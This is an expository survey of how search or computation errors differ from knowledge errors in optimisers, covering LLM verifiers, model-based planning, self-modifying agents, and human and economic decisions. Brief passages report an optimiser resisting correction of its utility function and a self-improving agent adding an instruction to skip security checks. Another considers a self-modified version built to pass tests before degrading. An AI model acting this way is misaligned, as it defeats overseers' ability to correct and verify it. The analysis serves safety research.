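Guided search also used more computation per solution, because it generated eight candidate steps for every one it kept. Its coverage still rose with the number of solutions, but more slowly than that of repeated sampling, so it falls behind in the table.

Another experiment by Yu and colleagues comes closer to increasing search alone. They kept the number of solutions at eight and gave the verifier more candidate steps to choose from. Coverage did not improve and sometimes fell, even though a larger pool is more likely to contain a good step.

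To find out why, they examined the problems that guided search failed to solve. They completed each partial solution several times and called it valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77 to 89 percent of the failures, the language model had produced valid partial solutions at every step, but at some step the verifier had ranked all the valid ones too low for the search to continue them. This test can overstate how often the language model's partial solutions were sound, since a poor one also counts as valid if one completion reaches the right answer by luck.

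Suppose each unguided solution has a 10 percent chance of being right, and the verifier discards every valid path on 40 percent of problems. Guided search then covers at most 60 percent of problems, however many solutions it produces. Repeated sampling passes 60 percent at the ninth solution and reaches 97 percent at the 32nd. More samples can never reduce its coverage, because it keeps every correct solution it finds.

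Repeated sampling has this advantage only if something can recognise the correct solution. A proof checker can do this for formal proofs, and tests can for some programs. A student who needs one answer to a homework problem still has to choose among 32, and a verifier that chooses for them can reintroduce the same errors.

Yu and colleagues also tried following the verifier less strictly, by choosing partial solutions at random with higher chances for higher scores. This kept at least one valid path more often than strict selection did. On MATH, the improvement was 2.8 percentage points when the scores still strongly influenced the choice and 6.1 points when the choice was close to random. The scores may still be useful, since the search needs only one valid path among the eight it keeps, and random selection probably keeps a more varied set than strict ranking does.

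Both language models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2025, and Yu and colleagues did not test larger verifiers or more training data. Better verifiers might move the crossing point well beyond 32 solutions. It would disappear only if verifiers kept at least one valid path on every problem that sampling can solve.

### Planning further ahead with a learned model

A robot or game-playing program can learn to predict the results of its actions and then use those predictions to search for a good plan. Looking further ahead takes more computation but can make the search less thorough. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an artificial example in which the agent's predictions are perfect.

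The agent walks along a chain of states towards a reward at the end. At each step, one of ten actions moves it forward, and the other nine lead to a dead end. The agent imagines 1,000 random sequences of actions and follows the one with the highest value. If it plans n steps ahead, the chance that at least one sequence avoids the dead end is

1 − (1 − 1/10^n)^1000

The chance is about 63 percent for three steps and one in ten million for ten steps. Keeping it at 63 percent for ten steps would take 10 billion sequences. The agent knows everything it needs, so the failure comes entirely from insufficient computation, even though the ten-step plan uses more computation than the three-step plan. Jiang and colleagues' planner had a similar problem on RockSample.

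With a learned model, prediction errors add to the problem. *HaM-World* (2026) describes an agent that plans six steps ahead by default and replans after every action. The paper tested longer horizons on four simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure run. Performance fell on three of the four tasks once the horizon passed a point between 6 and 14 steps, and each decision took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long.

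The agent's predictions also became less accurate the further ahead it looked. On the running task, the average error more than doubled between three and seven steps ahead. Its predictions were better than those of a leading rival, TD-MPC2, on all four tasks at three steps ahead, but worse on all four at 20 steps. These errors probably explain part of the loss from longer planning. But if the agent compared the same number of plans at every horizon, it also searched a smaller share of the possible plans at longer horizons, as in the chain example.

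### Does a more accurate model make planning safer?

If prediction errors cause the harm, a more accurate model should let an agent plan for more distant goals. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, found the opposite in a small test. The test used LeWorldModel, which learns to predict how a scene will change, on a task in which a dot moves between two rooms through a door. Singh compared three trained versions whose next-step prediction errors differed by a factor of seven. Near goals were positions 25 frames ahead in a recorded journey, and far goals were 100 frames ahead.

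| Version | Near goals, 50 steps allowed | Far goals, 50 steps allowed | Far goals, 150 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate (Singh's corrected version) | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Middle (released by LeWorldModel's developers) | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Least accurate (Singh's earlier version) | 78% | 54% | 80% |

More accurate versions were more successful when the goal was near. When the goal was far, the least accurate version did best by a wide margin, and the other two ended up further from the goal on average than an agent acting at random.

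This is weak evidence. There were only three versions, each trained once, and each success rate comes from 50 attempts. Even the difference between 94 and 84 percent could be due to chance. The far goals were also unusual, because they all came from recordings in which the original agent had run out of time, usually without reaching its target. In another experiment, Singh found a 39-point difference between two types of goal with one version, but no clear difference with the corrected version. The far-goal result could also be specific to these versions.

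The table also varies the distance of the goal and the time allowed for acting, but not the amount of search. Singh made one comparison that changed only the search. The planner improves its plan in rounds, and the released version reached 42 of 50 near goals with either 10 rounds or 30.

### Why the same search helped one agent and harmed another

Chang and colleagues offer a more specific explanation of when search does harm, based on two similar learning agents. Normally, TD-MPC2 plans three steps ahead, while MR.Q acts without planning, using the output of a policy network, a program trained to choose good actions. Chang and colleagues removed the planning procedure from TD-MPC2 and added it to MR.Q.

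Planning improved TD-MPC2 on 11 of 12 tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard benchmark for controlling simulated bodies. It made MR.Q worse on the same suite. For example, MR.Q's score for making a humanoid stand fell by 757 points on a 1,000-point scale. MR.Q's predictions were about as accurate as TD-MPC2's, so prediction error could not explain the difference.

Chang and colleagues trace the harm to the value function, which estimates the reward an agent can expect after the end of its three-step plan. The agent learns this function by evaluating actions from its policy network, but planning leads it to take different actions. The data it collects then no longer match the actions it evaluates, and the estimates become less reliable. They found that adding planning to MR.Q produced large overestimates in nearly every task. On five tasks from another benchmark, Gym, planning helped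 MR.Q only where the overestimate was smallest.

This is the optimiser's curse again. Suppose an agent knows that a familiar action is worth 10. It also considers 100 unfamiliar actions worth 9 each, and its estimates of their values have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 100 estimates will average about 11.5, so the agent will usually choose a worse action. If it considered only one unfamiliar action, it would make this mistake 16 percent of the time.

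They tested pessimistic value estimates as a remedy. Their new agent, MRS.Q, is a version of MR.Q that plans, trains ten value functions and uses the lowest of their ten estimates. In the example, if the agent makes ten independent estimates for each unfamiliar action and keeps the lowest, the highest of the 100 results averages about 8.7, so the agent usually stays with the familiar action.

The table compares average scores on four benchmarks. The Gym scores are relative to those of an older algorithm, and the others are fractions of 1,000 points. For MRS.Q with two value functions, each score is the full MRS.Q score minus the reported drop in performance.

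| Benchmark | MR.Q, no planning | MR.Q with planning added | MRS.Q, two value functions | MRS.Q, ten value functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Humanoid without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Humanoid with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.58 |

With two value functions, MRS.Q did worse on every benchmark than MR.Q without planning. With ten, it did better on three of the four, and using twenty made little further difference. Pessimism was least useful on the DeepMind Control tasks, possibly because they give rewards more steadily and don't end early when the agent fails.

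This comparison is less controlled than the one in translation. Stahlberg and Byrne changed the search after training, so the model stayed the same. Here the agents planned during training, so planning changed their data and therefore their value functions. Having ten value functions might also help an agent that doesn't plan, so some of the gain over MR.Q may not come from search. Still, the same three-step planning procedure went from harmful to useful on most of these benchmarks when the agent had a more cautious estimate of the reward beyond the end of its plan.

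## Does either error grow when an agent can change itself?

When an agent can change how it makes decisions, a bad change affects every later choice. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) compares computation error and knowledge error in such agents. In its model, the worst-case loss from imperfect optimisation grows exponentially over time, while the loss from inaccurate knowledge stays constant.

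### A perfect optimiser that can rewrite itself

The model comes from *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016). At every step, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the policy it will use for its next choice. It receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts later utility by a factor γ per step, so a perfect future is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9.

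Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent's ability to change itself does no harm if the agent optimises perfectly, predicts how each change will affect its later behaviour, and judges the results by its current utility function. Every policy it later adopts is then as good as the original, as measured by the original utility function. In one example, a chess program finds a bug that would let it replace its utility function with one that always returns the highest value. The program does not use the bug, because it would then have no reason to win games. An earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) covered an agent that changes itself only for a strict gain, and Everitt and colleagues extend the result to agents that break ties arbitrarily.

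### Four imperfect agents

Tětek and colleagues relax the assumption of perfection in four ways. An ε-optimiser knows everything it needs but makes computation errors, so its expected discounted utility can be up to ε below the best achievable. The other three agents optimise perfectly but have inaccurate knowledge. An ε-misaligned agent's utility function may be wrong by up to ε at any step. An ε-ignorant agent may be wrong by up to ε about the probability of any set of next observations from its environment. An impatient agent discounts the future more steeply than it should.

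The loss at step t is the difference between what the agent can expect from then on and the best it could expect from the same situation. Tětek and colleagues don't discount this loss for being far in the future. The table shows the worst-case limits for ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9.

| Fault | Limit on the loss at step t | Step 1 | Step 20 | Step 50 | Step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect optimisation | ε/γ^(t−1), up to 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 | 0.07 | 1.75 | 10 |
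| Wrong utility function | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Wrong beliefs | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

The same value of ε represents a different size of error for each agent. For the imperfect optimiser, 0.01 is an amount of value out of a whole future worth 10. For the misaligned agent, it is an error in the utility of every step, and for the ignorant agent, it is an error in probability at every step. For their limits to start at 0.01 like the optimiser's, the misaligned agent's utility function could be wrong by only 0.0005, and the ignorant agent's probabilities by only about 0.00006. The table is therefore useful for comparing how the losses change over time, but not for comparing their sizes.

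The impatient agent's loss also stays constant, but it can be very large. Suppose that the correct discount factor is 0.99, which makes a perfect future, with a reward of 1 at every step, worth 100, and that the agent uses 0.9. It can choose a reward of 1 per step for seven steps and then nothing, or nothing for seven steps and then 1 per step for ever. It chooses the early rewards, because it values them at 5.2 and the later ones at 4.8. With the correct discount factor, the early rewards are worth 6.8 and the later ones 93.2, so the agent loses about 86. The worst possible loss is about 87.

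### Why small optimisation errors compound

At step 1, the agent discounts a loss of d at step t to γ^(t−1) · d. If it can make errors as large as ε at step 1, it can accept a change that causes a loss of ε/γ^(t−1) at step t. With γ = 0.9, a loss of 1.75 at step 50 counts as only 0.01 at step 1.

Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come close to this limit. Suppose it can either work, for a utility of 1, or idle, for a utility of 0, and at each step it replaces itself with a new version. The first 66 versions work and all later ones idle. Measured from step 1, the loss from idling is 10 × 0.9^66, or just under 0.01, so the original agent is still an ε-optimiser. Measured from step 50, when only 17 steps of work remain, the loss is 10 × 0.9^17, or about 1.67, and from step 67 it is the full 10.

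Better optimisation only postpones the collapse. If ε is a hundred times smaller, the limit reaches 10 at step 111 instead of step 67. Steeper discounting makes the collapse happen sooner. With γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the limit reaches 2, the value of a perfect future, at step 9.

A large loss can also come early if it is unlikely. Suppose that a signal appears at the first step with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the agent changes itself into a version that works unless it has seen the signal. The expected cost at step 1 is 0.001 × 9 = 0.009, which is within the allowed error, but in the rare case the agent idles from step 2 onwards. (Tětek and colleagues give a similar example but attach the loss to the common case, which would cost about 9, so they seem to have swapped the two cases.)

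In a 2021 presentation of the paper, Tětek and colleagues called exponential discounting "the culprit". Without discounting, an agent that starts a 100-step task within 0.01 of the best possible total cannot have an expected loss above 0.01 later. If the agent's owner wants to maximise discounted value, the collapse hardly matters, because it reduces that value by less than 0.01. It does matter to an owner who cares as much about later steps as earlier ones and used discounting only to make planning manageable.

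### Why knowledge errors stay the same size

A perfect optimiser with wrong beliefs never accepts a change that it expects to make things worse, however small or distant the harm. Its later versions therefore remain optimal according to the same beliefs.

The same limit then applies at every step. If the agent misjudges the value of every policy by at most e, the policy it ranks highest is at most 2e worse than the best one, because it may overrate its choice by e and underrate the best policy by e. If the discount weights sum to 10, a utility error of at most 0.01 per step adds up to at most 0.1, so the loss is at most 0.2. For example, if careful work is worth 1 and careless work 0.98, but the agent values both at 0.99, it may always work carelessly. It then loses 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, whether the loss is measured from step 1 or step 1,000.

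Damage can keep accumulating under a constant limit. Suppose a machine produces a reward of 1 per step until it breaks. Gentle use never breaks it, while rough use has a 2 percent chance of breaking it at each step. An agent that believes the chance is 1 percent for both may always choose rough use. The agent's loss is about 1.5 while the machine works and zero once it has broken, because no agent could do better from there. After 67 steps of rough use, there is about a 74 percent chance that the machine has broken, and if it has, the loss no longer includes that damage.

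A constant error may also be hard to remove. Everitt and colleagues warn that a perfect optimiser with the wrong utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. The optimiser may also change itself to explore less, which could prevent it from discovering that its beliefs are wrong.

### Which assumptions matter?

Tětek and colleagues limit the optimisation error only at the start but limit the knowledge errors in every situation the agent could reach, and the contrast between the two errors depends heavily on this choice. An optimiser that stayed within 0.01 of the best at every step would never lose more than 0.01. Conversely, an agent could know exactly how the world works for the first 66 steps but wrongly believe that idling will be better than working after that. Its loss would start below 0.01 and reach 10 at step 67, even if it optimised perfectly and never changed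 itself.

Either error can therefore grow if the only guarantee concerns present value. Self-modification lets an imperfect optimiser replace the procedure that kept its choices good. In the model, an agent can change its policy but cannot damage its beliefs, whereas real agents may be able to do both.

The model also assumes that the agent understands self-modification. Everitt and colleagues consider a perfect optimiser that expects to keep using its present policy whatever changes it makes to itself. It is indifferent between harmless and disastrous changes, and may make one with arbitrarily bad results. This is a knowledge error, and self-modification makes it much worse.

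*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) gives another reason knowledge errors might grow. Suppose an agent predicts coin tosses and can add an exception to its rules after every mistake. Each exception improves its record on past tosses, but the agent never gets better at predicting the next one. The paper proves that a learner that changes itself keeps its general guarantees of learning if and only if there is a fixed limit on the flexibility of all the rules it could ever reach. These guarantees cover every possible source of data, so an agent without them may still learn well in a particular case. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that unrestricted changes could also make outside correction ineffective, because the agent might no longer learn anything general from a limited number of corrections.

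An experiment with AI agents shows a knowledge error passing from one version to the next. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Roesner and Kohno let an agent improve itself on tasks that involved websites with unverified security certificates. The agent added a permanent instruction to skip the security check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further improvement on clean tasks. The experiment doesn't show that the error grew. Pu and colleagues consider it an open question how the formal results apply to systems that repeatedly revise their own methods of improvement.

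The result is also pessimistic because Tětek and colleagues let the agent make any change at any time and look for the worst case. They stress that not every imperfect optimiser will deteriorate this much. They also calculate the losses from random knowledge errors. In their examples, random errors of 0.01 cause losses of about 0.05 when they are in the utility function and 0.11 when they are in beliefs, far below the limits of 0.2 and 1.65. They suggest a similar calculation for imperfect optimisation as future work. The model also leaves little room for improvement, because an agent that starts within 0.01 of the best can gain at most 0.01 in present value by changing itself.

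### Can poor optimisation still protect against a bad proxy?

Stahlberg and Byrne's translation system did better when its search was incomplete, but this does not contradict the result here, because the imperfect optimiser in the model has the right utility function and beliefs. Its proxy is the true goal, so stopping short can only make the outcome worse. For an agent with several faults, Tětek and colleagues add the separate limits together. With ε = 0.01 for the first three faults and the correct discount factor, the total is 1.86 at step 1 and 3.60 at step 50. The sum is a valid upper limit, but it does not account for one fault offsetting another.

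Suppose instead that each step of work, which the agent values at 1, does one unit of harm, while idling does none. The agent that starts idling at step 67 then avoids harm worth 10, but only by luck, since nothing in the model makes an imperfect agent tend towards harmless behaviour.

Imperfect optimisation can prevent at most the loss that perfect optimisation of the proxy would cause. With a utility error of 0.01, that loss is 0.2, far less than the 10 that the agent could eventually lose by changing itself badly. If the utility function is badly wrong, the benefit of imperfect optimisation could be much larger.

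### Outside correction

Tětek and colleagues assume that nobody corrects the agent, but they prove that returning to the original policy loses at most ε as long as that policy would still be within ε of the best. This suggests keeping a copy of the original. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports related evidence from AI agents that inherit failures from earlier versions. The agents recovered better when the editing started from the initial version than from the failed one, though the advantage varied with the system doing the editing.

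Someone can also test each change before the agent adopts it. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, study agents that edit their own instructions, code and tools but keep the same language model. Their rule accepts an edit only if tests show a large enough gain on tasks the agent used to fail and a small enough change on tasks it used to complete. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the agent fails 20 percent of its tasks. If an edit's gains on those tasks add 0.06 to the overall average, and it changes scores on the other tasks by at most 0.05 on average, the overall gain is at least 0.06 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.02. The rule also subtracts a margin for sampling error.

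Cai and colleagues prove that, with high probability, these guaranteed gains add up over successive edits. The proof assumes that the tests measure the right thing, so the result doesn't hold if they measure a bad proxy. The rule also stops accepting edits once the agent is so good that the remaining gains are smaller than the losses the rule allows for.

Conitzer (*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, 2026) doubts that people could stay involved if AI systems improved themselves very quickly, since people might be too slow or unable to understand the changes. If they left the job of correcting errors to an AI system, that system would be the last one they could check, and any mistake in it could carry forward.

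Testing each version would stop the agent that idles from step 67, because the first idling version would fail. It might not stop an agent that adopts a single version programmed to work until step 66 and then idle. That version would pass any test of its current performance, so the tester would have to examine its code or simulate later steps to find the fault.

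## How can one tell which source caused a failure?

When an optimiser's proxy values can be inspected, one comparison can often identify the source of a failure. Ng (2018) calls this comparison the "Optimization Verification test" in *Machine Learning Yearning*, a practical guide for engineers. The test compares the proxy value of the action the optimiser chose with that of an action known to be better. If the better action has the higher proxy value, the search failed to find it. If its proxy value is equal or lower, the proxy is wrong, because it gives the optimiser no basis for choosing the better action even if the search finds it.

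Ng's main example is a speech recogniser that scores possible transcripts of a recording and uses beam search to look for the one with the highest score. Someone says "I love machine learning" and the system returns "I love robots". If the correct sentence scores higher than the one returned, the engineers should improve the search, for example by widening the beam. Otherwise they should improve the scoring. Ng recommends repeating the test on many mistakes. If 95 percent turn out to be scoring errors, even a perfect search would remove only about 5 percent of the mistakes.

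The better action doesn't have to be the best one. In another example, a program learns to land a helicopter with the engine off, but its landings are bumpier than a human pilot's. The engineers calculate the reward that the pilot's landing would have earned. If that reward is higher than the program's, the learning algorithm is failing to maximise the reward. If not, the reward function strikes the wrong balance between a smooth landing and an accurate one.

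Among the five school timetables, C is the best but E has the highest proxy value. With a search budget of k = 2, the optimiser chooses B even though C has a higher proxy value, 6 against 4, so the search caused the failure. At k = 5, it chooses E, which has a proxy value of 10 against C's 6, so the proxy caused the failure.

### What the test can miss

The result at k = 2 is correct but could lead to the wrong repair. If the school responded by completing the search, it would choose E, the worst timetable. The test finds only the first obstacle between the chosen action and the better one, so it needs repeating after each change.

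The result can also depend on which better action the tester uses for comparison. Suppose there is a sixth timetable, F, which is better than B but has a proxy value of only 3. At k = 2, comparing B with C reveals a search error, while comparing B with F reveals a fault in the proxy. Both findings are right, but correcting the proxy alone would not lead the school to F, because it never examines F.

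Ng applies the test only to mistakes, so it misses good outputs that a better search would replace with worse ones. At k = 3, for example, the school chooses C, the best timetable, but a complete search would choose E instead. Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search spoiled many adequate translations in this way. Ng's 5 percent is therefore an upper limit on the mistakes that a better search could remove, and a better search might also add new ones. Engineers can check for this by taking a good output and looking for worse ones with higher scores.

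Somebody also has to recognise a better action. This is easy with a speech recording, which anyone can play back, but much harder with an economic policy whose effects take decades to appear.

Ng describes another method for systems made of several parts, in which the tester repairs one part by hand and runs the rest. In one example, a first program finds cats in a photograph and crops the image, and a second decides whether the cat is Siamese. If the answer is wrong, the tester replaces the crop with a hand-drawn one. If the answer is then right, the first program was at fault, and otherwise the second was. Ng notes that the order of repair can slightly change the results, just as the order of correction changes how the shortfall is divided.

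### Exchanging lists of candidates

Another system can supply the better actions. In *Analyzing Neural MT Search and Model Performance*, Niehues, Cho and colleagues (2017) had each translation system use beam search to list its 50 best translations of a sentence, then had other systems choose from that list. If a weak system chooses well from a strong system's list, its own search may have caused its errors. But the weak system's search did produce good translations, and the system failed to rank them highest, if a strong system can choose well from its list.

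The table gives BLEU scores for English translations of German telephone conversations. The combined model averages the predictions of several versions of the single model, saved at different points in training. The last row gives the best possible score for someone who could consult the human translation when choosing.

| Chosen by | From the single model's list | From the combined model's list |
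|---|---|---|
| Single model | 34.6 | 35.9 |
| Combined model | 38.4 | 38.8 |
| Human translation as guide | 53.9 | 56.5 |

The combined model did almost as well when choosing from the single model's list of translations as from its own. The single model's search had therefore found better translations than the ones the model chose, and most of the gap between the two systems came from scoring.

An improvement after a change of candidates is not enough to establish a search error. The tester also has to compare the proxy values. The single model also improved by 1.3 points when it chose from the combined model's list, but Niehues and colleagues found that it gave its choice from that list the higher score for only 2.5 percent of sentences, and its choice from its own list the higher score for 90.7 percent. The combined model's list mostly helped by leaving out poor translations that the single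 model would have ranked highly.

The 2.5 percent is a minimum, because this method detects a search error only if another system's list contains a higher-scoring translation. Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search revealed far more search errors in a different model, but correcting them usually made the translations worse. Both studies therefore suggest improving the model before the search.

### Errors in human judgement

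Psychologists cannot directly observe the values people assign to their options, so they look for patterns in people's errors. In *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (2016), Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues showed people a sequence of 2 to 16 "cards", each with a tilted pattern, at about three per second, and asked them which of two or three decks the cards came from. Each deck favoured a different angle, but the decks overlapped so much that a single card was weak evidence. The best strategy is to work out how strongly each card favours each deck, add up the evidence, and choose the deck with the highest total. People did substantially worse than this strategy would.

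Errors could arise in seeing the angles, in weighing and adding the evidence, or in selecting the answer. People select an answer only once per sequence, so the effect of selection errors should not depend on the number of cards. But the variability of people's choices rose almost in proportion to the number of cards, which ruled out selection errors as the explanation.

Errors in seeing would accumulate with each card, but they would have to be implausibly large to explain the results. The smallest difference in angle that people could reliably detect would have to be 19 degrees with two decks and 23 degrees with three, although the patterns were the same. In a second experiment, participants sometimes judged only the angle of the last card, and could detect differences of about 2.4 degrees. That left the weighing and adding of evidence as the main source of error.

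Drugowitsch and colleagues then separated systematic mistakes in this step from random imprecision. A systematic mistake, such as always giving too little weight to early cards, recurs whenever the same cards appear, while random imprecision varies from one occasion to the next. The researchers attributed about two-thirds of the loss from this step to imprecision, which wasted about 30 percent of the information in each card. At that rate, a person needs about ten cards to learn what a perfect calculator would learn from seven. *Premature commitment to uncertain decisions during human NMDA receptor hypofunction* used the same kind of model and again found errors only in weighing and adding the evidence, whether participants had taken ketamine or a placebo.

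The random part is clearly a computation error, since the participants had the evidence and combined it inaccurately. The systematic third could come from either source. It is a knowledge error if a person misremembers the angle that a deck favours, and a computation error if they ignore some cards to save effort. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* recommends comparing models that use either the ideal rule or a simpler one, each with and without imprecise calculation. Researchers who model the ideal rule only with perfect calculation may mistake imprecise calculation for the use of a simpler rule.

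Incomplete knowledge and insufficient computation sometimes produce the same behaviour. When people predict the next item in a sequence, they often give more weight to recent items. This would make sense if they believed that the process keeps changing, but *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* shows that they could also do it because precise inference takes effort. In its model, a person multiplies prior beliefs by the evidence, as probability theory requires, then raises the result to the power 1/(λ + 1), where λ reflects how much effort precision takes. With λ = 0.25, this power is 0.8, so each observation counts for 80 percent as much as the one after it. An experimenter could try to separate the explanations by convincing people that the process never changes, which should help those with a false belief, or by giving them a written tally of past outcomes,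 which should help those who find it hard to keep track.

Economists face a similar problem with consumers who ignore useful information. Handel and Schwartzstein (2018), in *Frictions or Mental Gaps*, distinguish "frictions", such as the effort or expense of searching, switching products or attending to information, from "mental gaps", such as false beliefs or a failure to think of something relevant. They argue that most studies of this behaviour do not separate the two. For example, a shopper may buy an expensive branded painkiller because comparing ingredients is too much trouble, or because they wrongly believe the cheap version is weaker. A shelf label stating that the ingredients are identical could help in both cases, so its success would not show which was the cause.

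### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Drugowitsch and colleagues used the distinction between systematic and random error to look inside one step of a decision. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied it to whole answers from language models. They wanted to know whether advanced AI systems are more likely to fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting incoherently. They gave each model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

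error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error due to variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if the model's answers vary randomly but are right on average.

They tested models from mid-2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors were less consistent on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Harder questions explain part of this, but even on the same question, a model's errors were much less consistent when it happened to reason for longer than usual, although its accuracy hardly changed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors were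 equally or less consistent, though this trend was noisy.

Knowledge errors and computation errors can each produce either bias or variance, as the two drivers from the opening example show, so one cannot identify the source of a failure from the pattern alone.

| Source of error | Same mistake every time | Different mistakes each time |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The driver follows an outdated map into the same closed road | The driver guesses at a junction that is not on the map |
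| Insufficient computation | The driver compares only the first two routes on the list | The driver compares two routes picked at random |

On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model's error-incoherence depends heavily on how it expresses ignorance. Hägele and colleagues use several error measures, including the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones (1 for the right option and 0 for the others). A model that knows nothing and picks an option at random has a bias² of 0.75 and a variance of 0.75, so its error-incoherence is 50 percent. If it instead reports a 25 percent chance for every option, its bias² is still 0.75, but its variance and error-incoherence are both zero. The model is equally ignorant in both cases, and more computation would not help in either. However, Hägele and colleagues asked their leading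 models for both probabilities and single answers, and found similar trends.

Averaging reduces variance without adding knowledge. Averaging ten answers from the guessing model lowers the variance from 0.75 to 0.075 but leaves the bias² at 0.75. Hägele and colleagues found the same with o4-mini, where the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged and the bias did not change.

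Limited computation can also produce bias in people. In *Late Bayesian inference in mental transformations*, Remington, Parks and Jazayeri (2018) found that people's answers became more biased when a task required more complex mental steps. People seem to compensate for unreliable calculations by relying more on what they already expect. This makes their answers less variable but shifts them all in the same direction. *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference* describes a model in which greater precision takes more mental resources, which makes people's probability estimates systematically less extreme than the true probabilities.

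### Training a model to be an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also ran an experiment that seems to separate learning a goal from learning to pursue it. They trained small networks, with between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a simple optimisation procedure that moves towards the lowest point of a four-dimensional landscape in steps of fixed length. The networks learned from 20,000 recorded runs of 4,096 steps each. Each trained network then made its own runs of 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points. The bias was the distance from the lowest point to the average end point, and the variance was the spread of the end points around their average.

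Bias and variance both fell as the networks grew larger, but bias fell much faster. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to follow it reliably over many steps.

The result doesn't fully support this interpretation. The networks always chose the most probable next step, so a network that started twice from the same place would follow the same path both times. The variance therefore measures differences between starting points, and some of it may reflect repeatable mistakes. For example, suppose that in one dimension the lowest point is 0 and the starting points are −4 and 4. A network that always stops halfway ends at −2 and 2. Its average end point is 0, so it has no bias, and all its error counts as variance even though it makes the same mistake every time.

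The networks also never received the objective itself, only positions and the steps that the original procedure took from them. A wrong step could mean that a network had learned the wrong rule, or that it had learned roughly the right rule but could not calculate it accurately. One could investigate this by training the same network on more journeys and checking whether its steps improved.

Hägele and colleagues also divide bias into two parts, a distinction closer to the one between knowledge and computation. The first part is the gap between a model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the second is the gap between that objective and what its designers intended. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, which had clear right answers. They expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for,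 but they warn that badly chosen training objectives could become the main source of error as models improve. Their experiments cannot measure this risk, because the objectives they used were sound.

### Central planning

A long dispute over central planning shows how much can depend on identifying the source of a failure. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a planner cannot collect the facts needed to run an economy, because they are scattered among millions of people and keep changing. For example, one person may know that a particular machine is idle. Hayek thought that a planner who had all the facts would face only a problem of logic.

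The economist Oskar Lange concentrated on that remaining problem. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), he described it as a set of simultaneous equations and suggested that an electronic computer could solve them in less than a second.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi doubted this in his 2012 essay *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*. He assumed that the time standard methods take to solve such problems exactly grows roughly with the number of products raised to the power 3.5. If a computer needs one minute to plan for 12,000 products, it would need about 60,000 years for 12 million. A rough plan might take far less time. Shalizi also pointed out that planners need some way to decide what the economy should produce, which a faster computer cannot supply.

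Shortages in a planned economy are consistent with both Lange's and Hayek's diagnoses. If Lange was right, the planners need better computers, but if Hayek was right, better computers would only find the best plan for an inaccurate model of the economy. In principle, Ng's test could help to settle the matter. Economists would use the planners' own model to score a plan that both sides accept as better than the one adopted. If it scored higher than the adopted plan, the planners had failed to find it, and if it scored lower, their model was wrong. The two sides would first have to agree on what makes one plan better than another.

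### When the goal is also unknown

Ng's engineers know what they want the system to do and can read its scores, but an observer who sees only a person's behaviour has neither advantage. Mindermann and Armstrong show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that such an observer cannot infer what the person wants without assumptions about how the person plans.

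They describe a person as a pair of a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and limitations. They assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more observation adds nothing. Even then, every possible reward function fits the behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

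For example, a chess player who keeps losing may want to win and play badly, or may want to lose and play well. To construct this kind of reversal in general, Mindermann and Armstrong define a planner −p that treats any reward function as p would treat its opposite. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

so someone with the opposite goal and the opposite planner behaves identically. Other explanations are even less informative. The person may want nothing and act from fixed habit, or may want to do exactly what they do at every moment and plan perfectly.

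Because every reward function fits the behaviour, someone trying to help the person cannot rule any of them out. An earlier theorem implies that, whatever the helper does, at least one of these functions makes the resulting shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible one.

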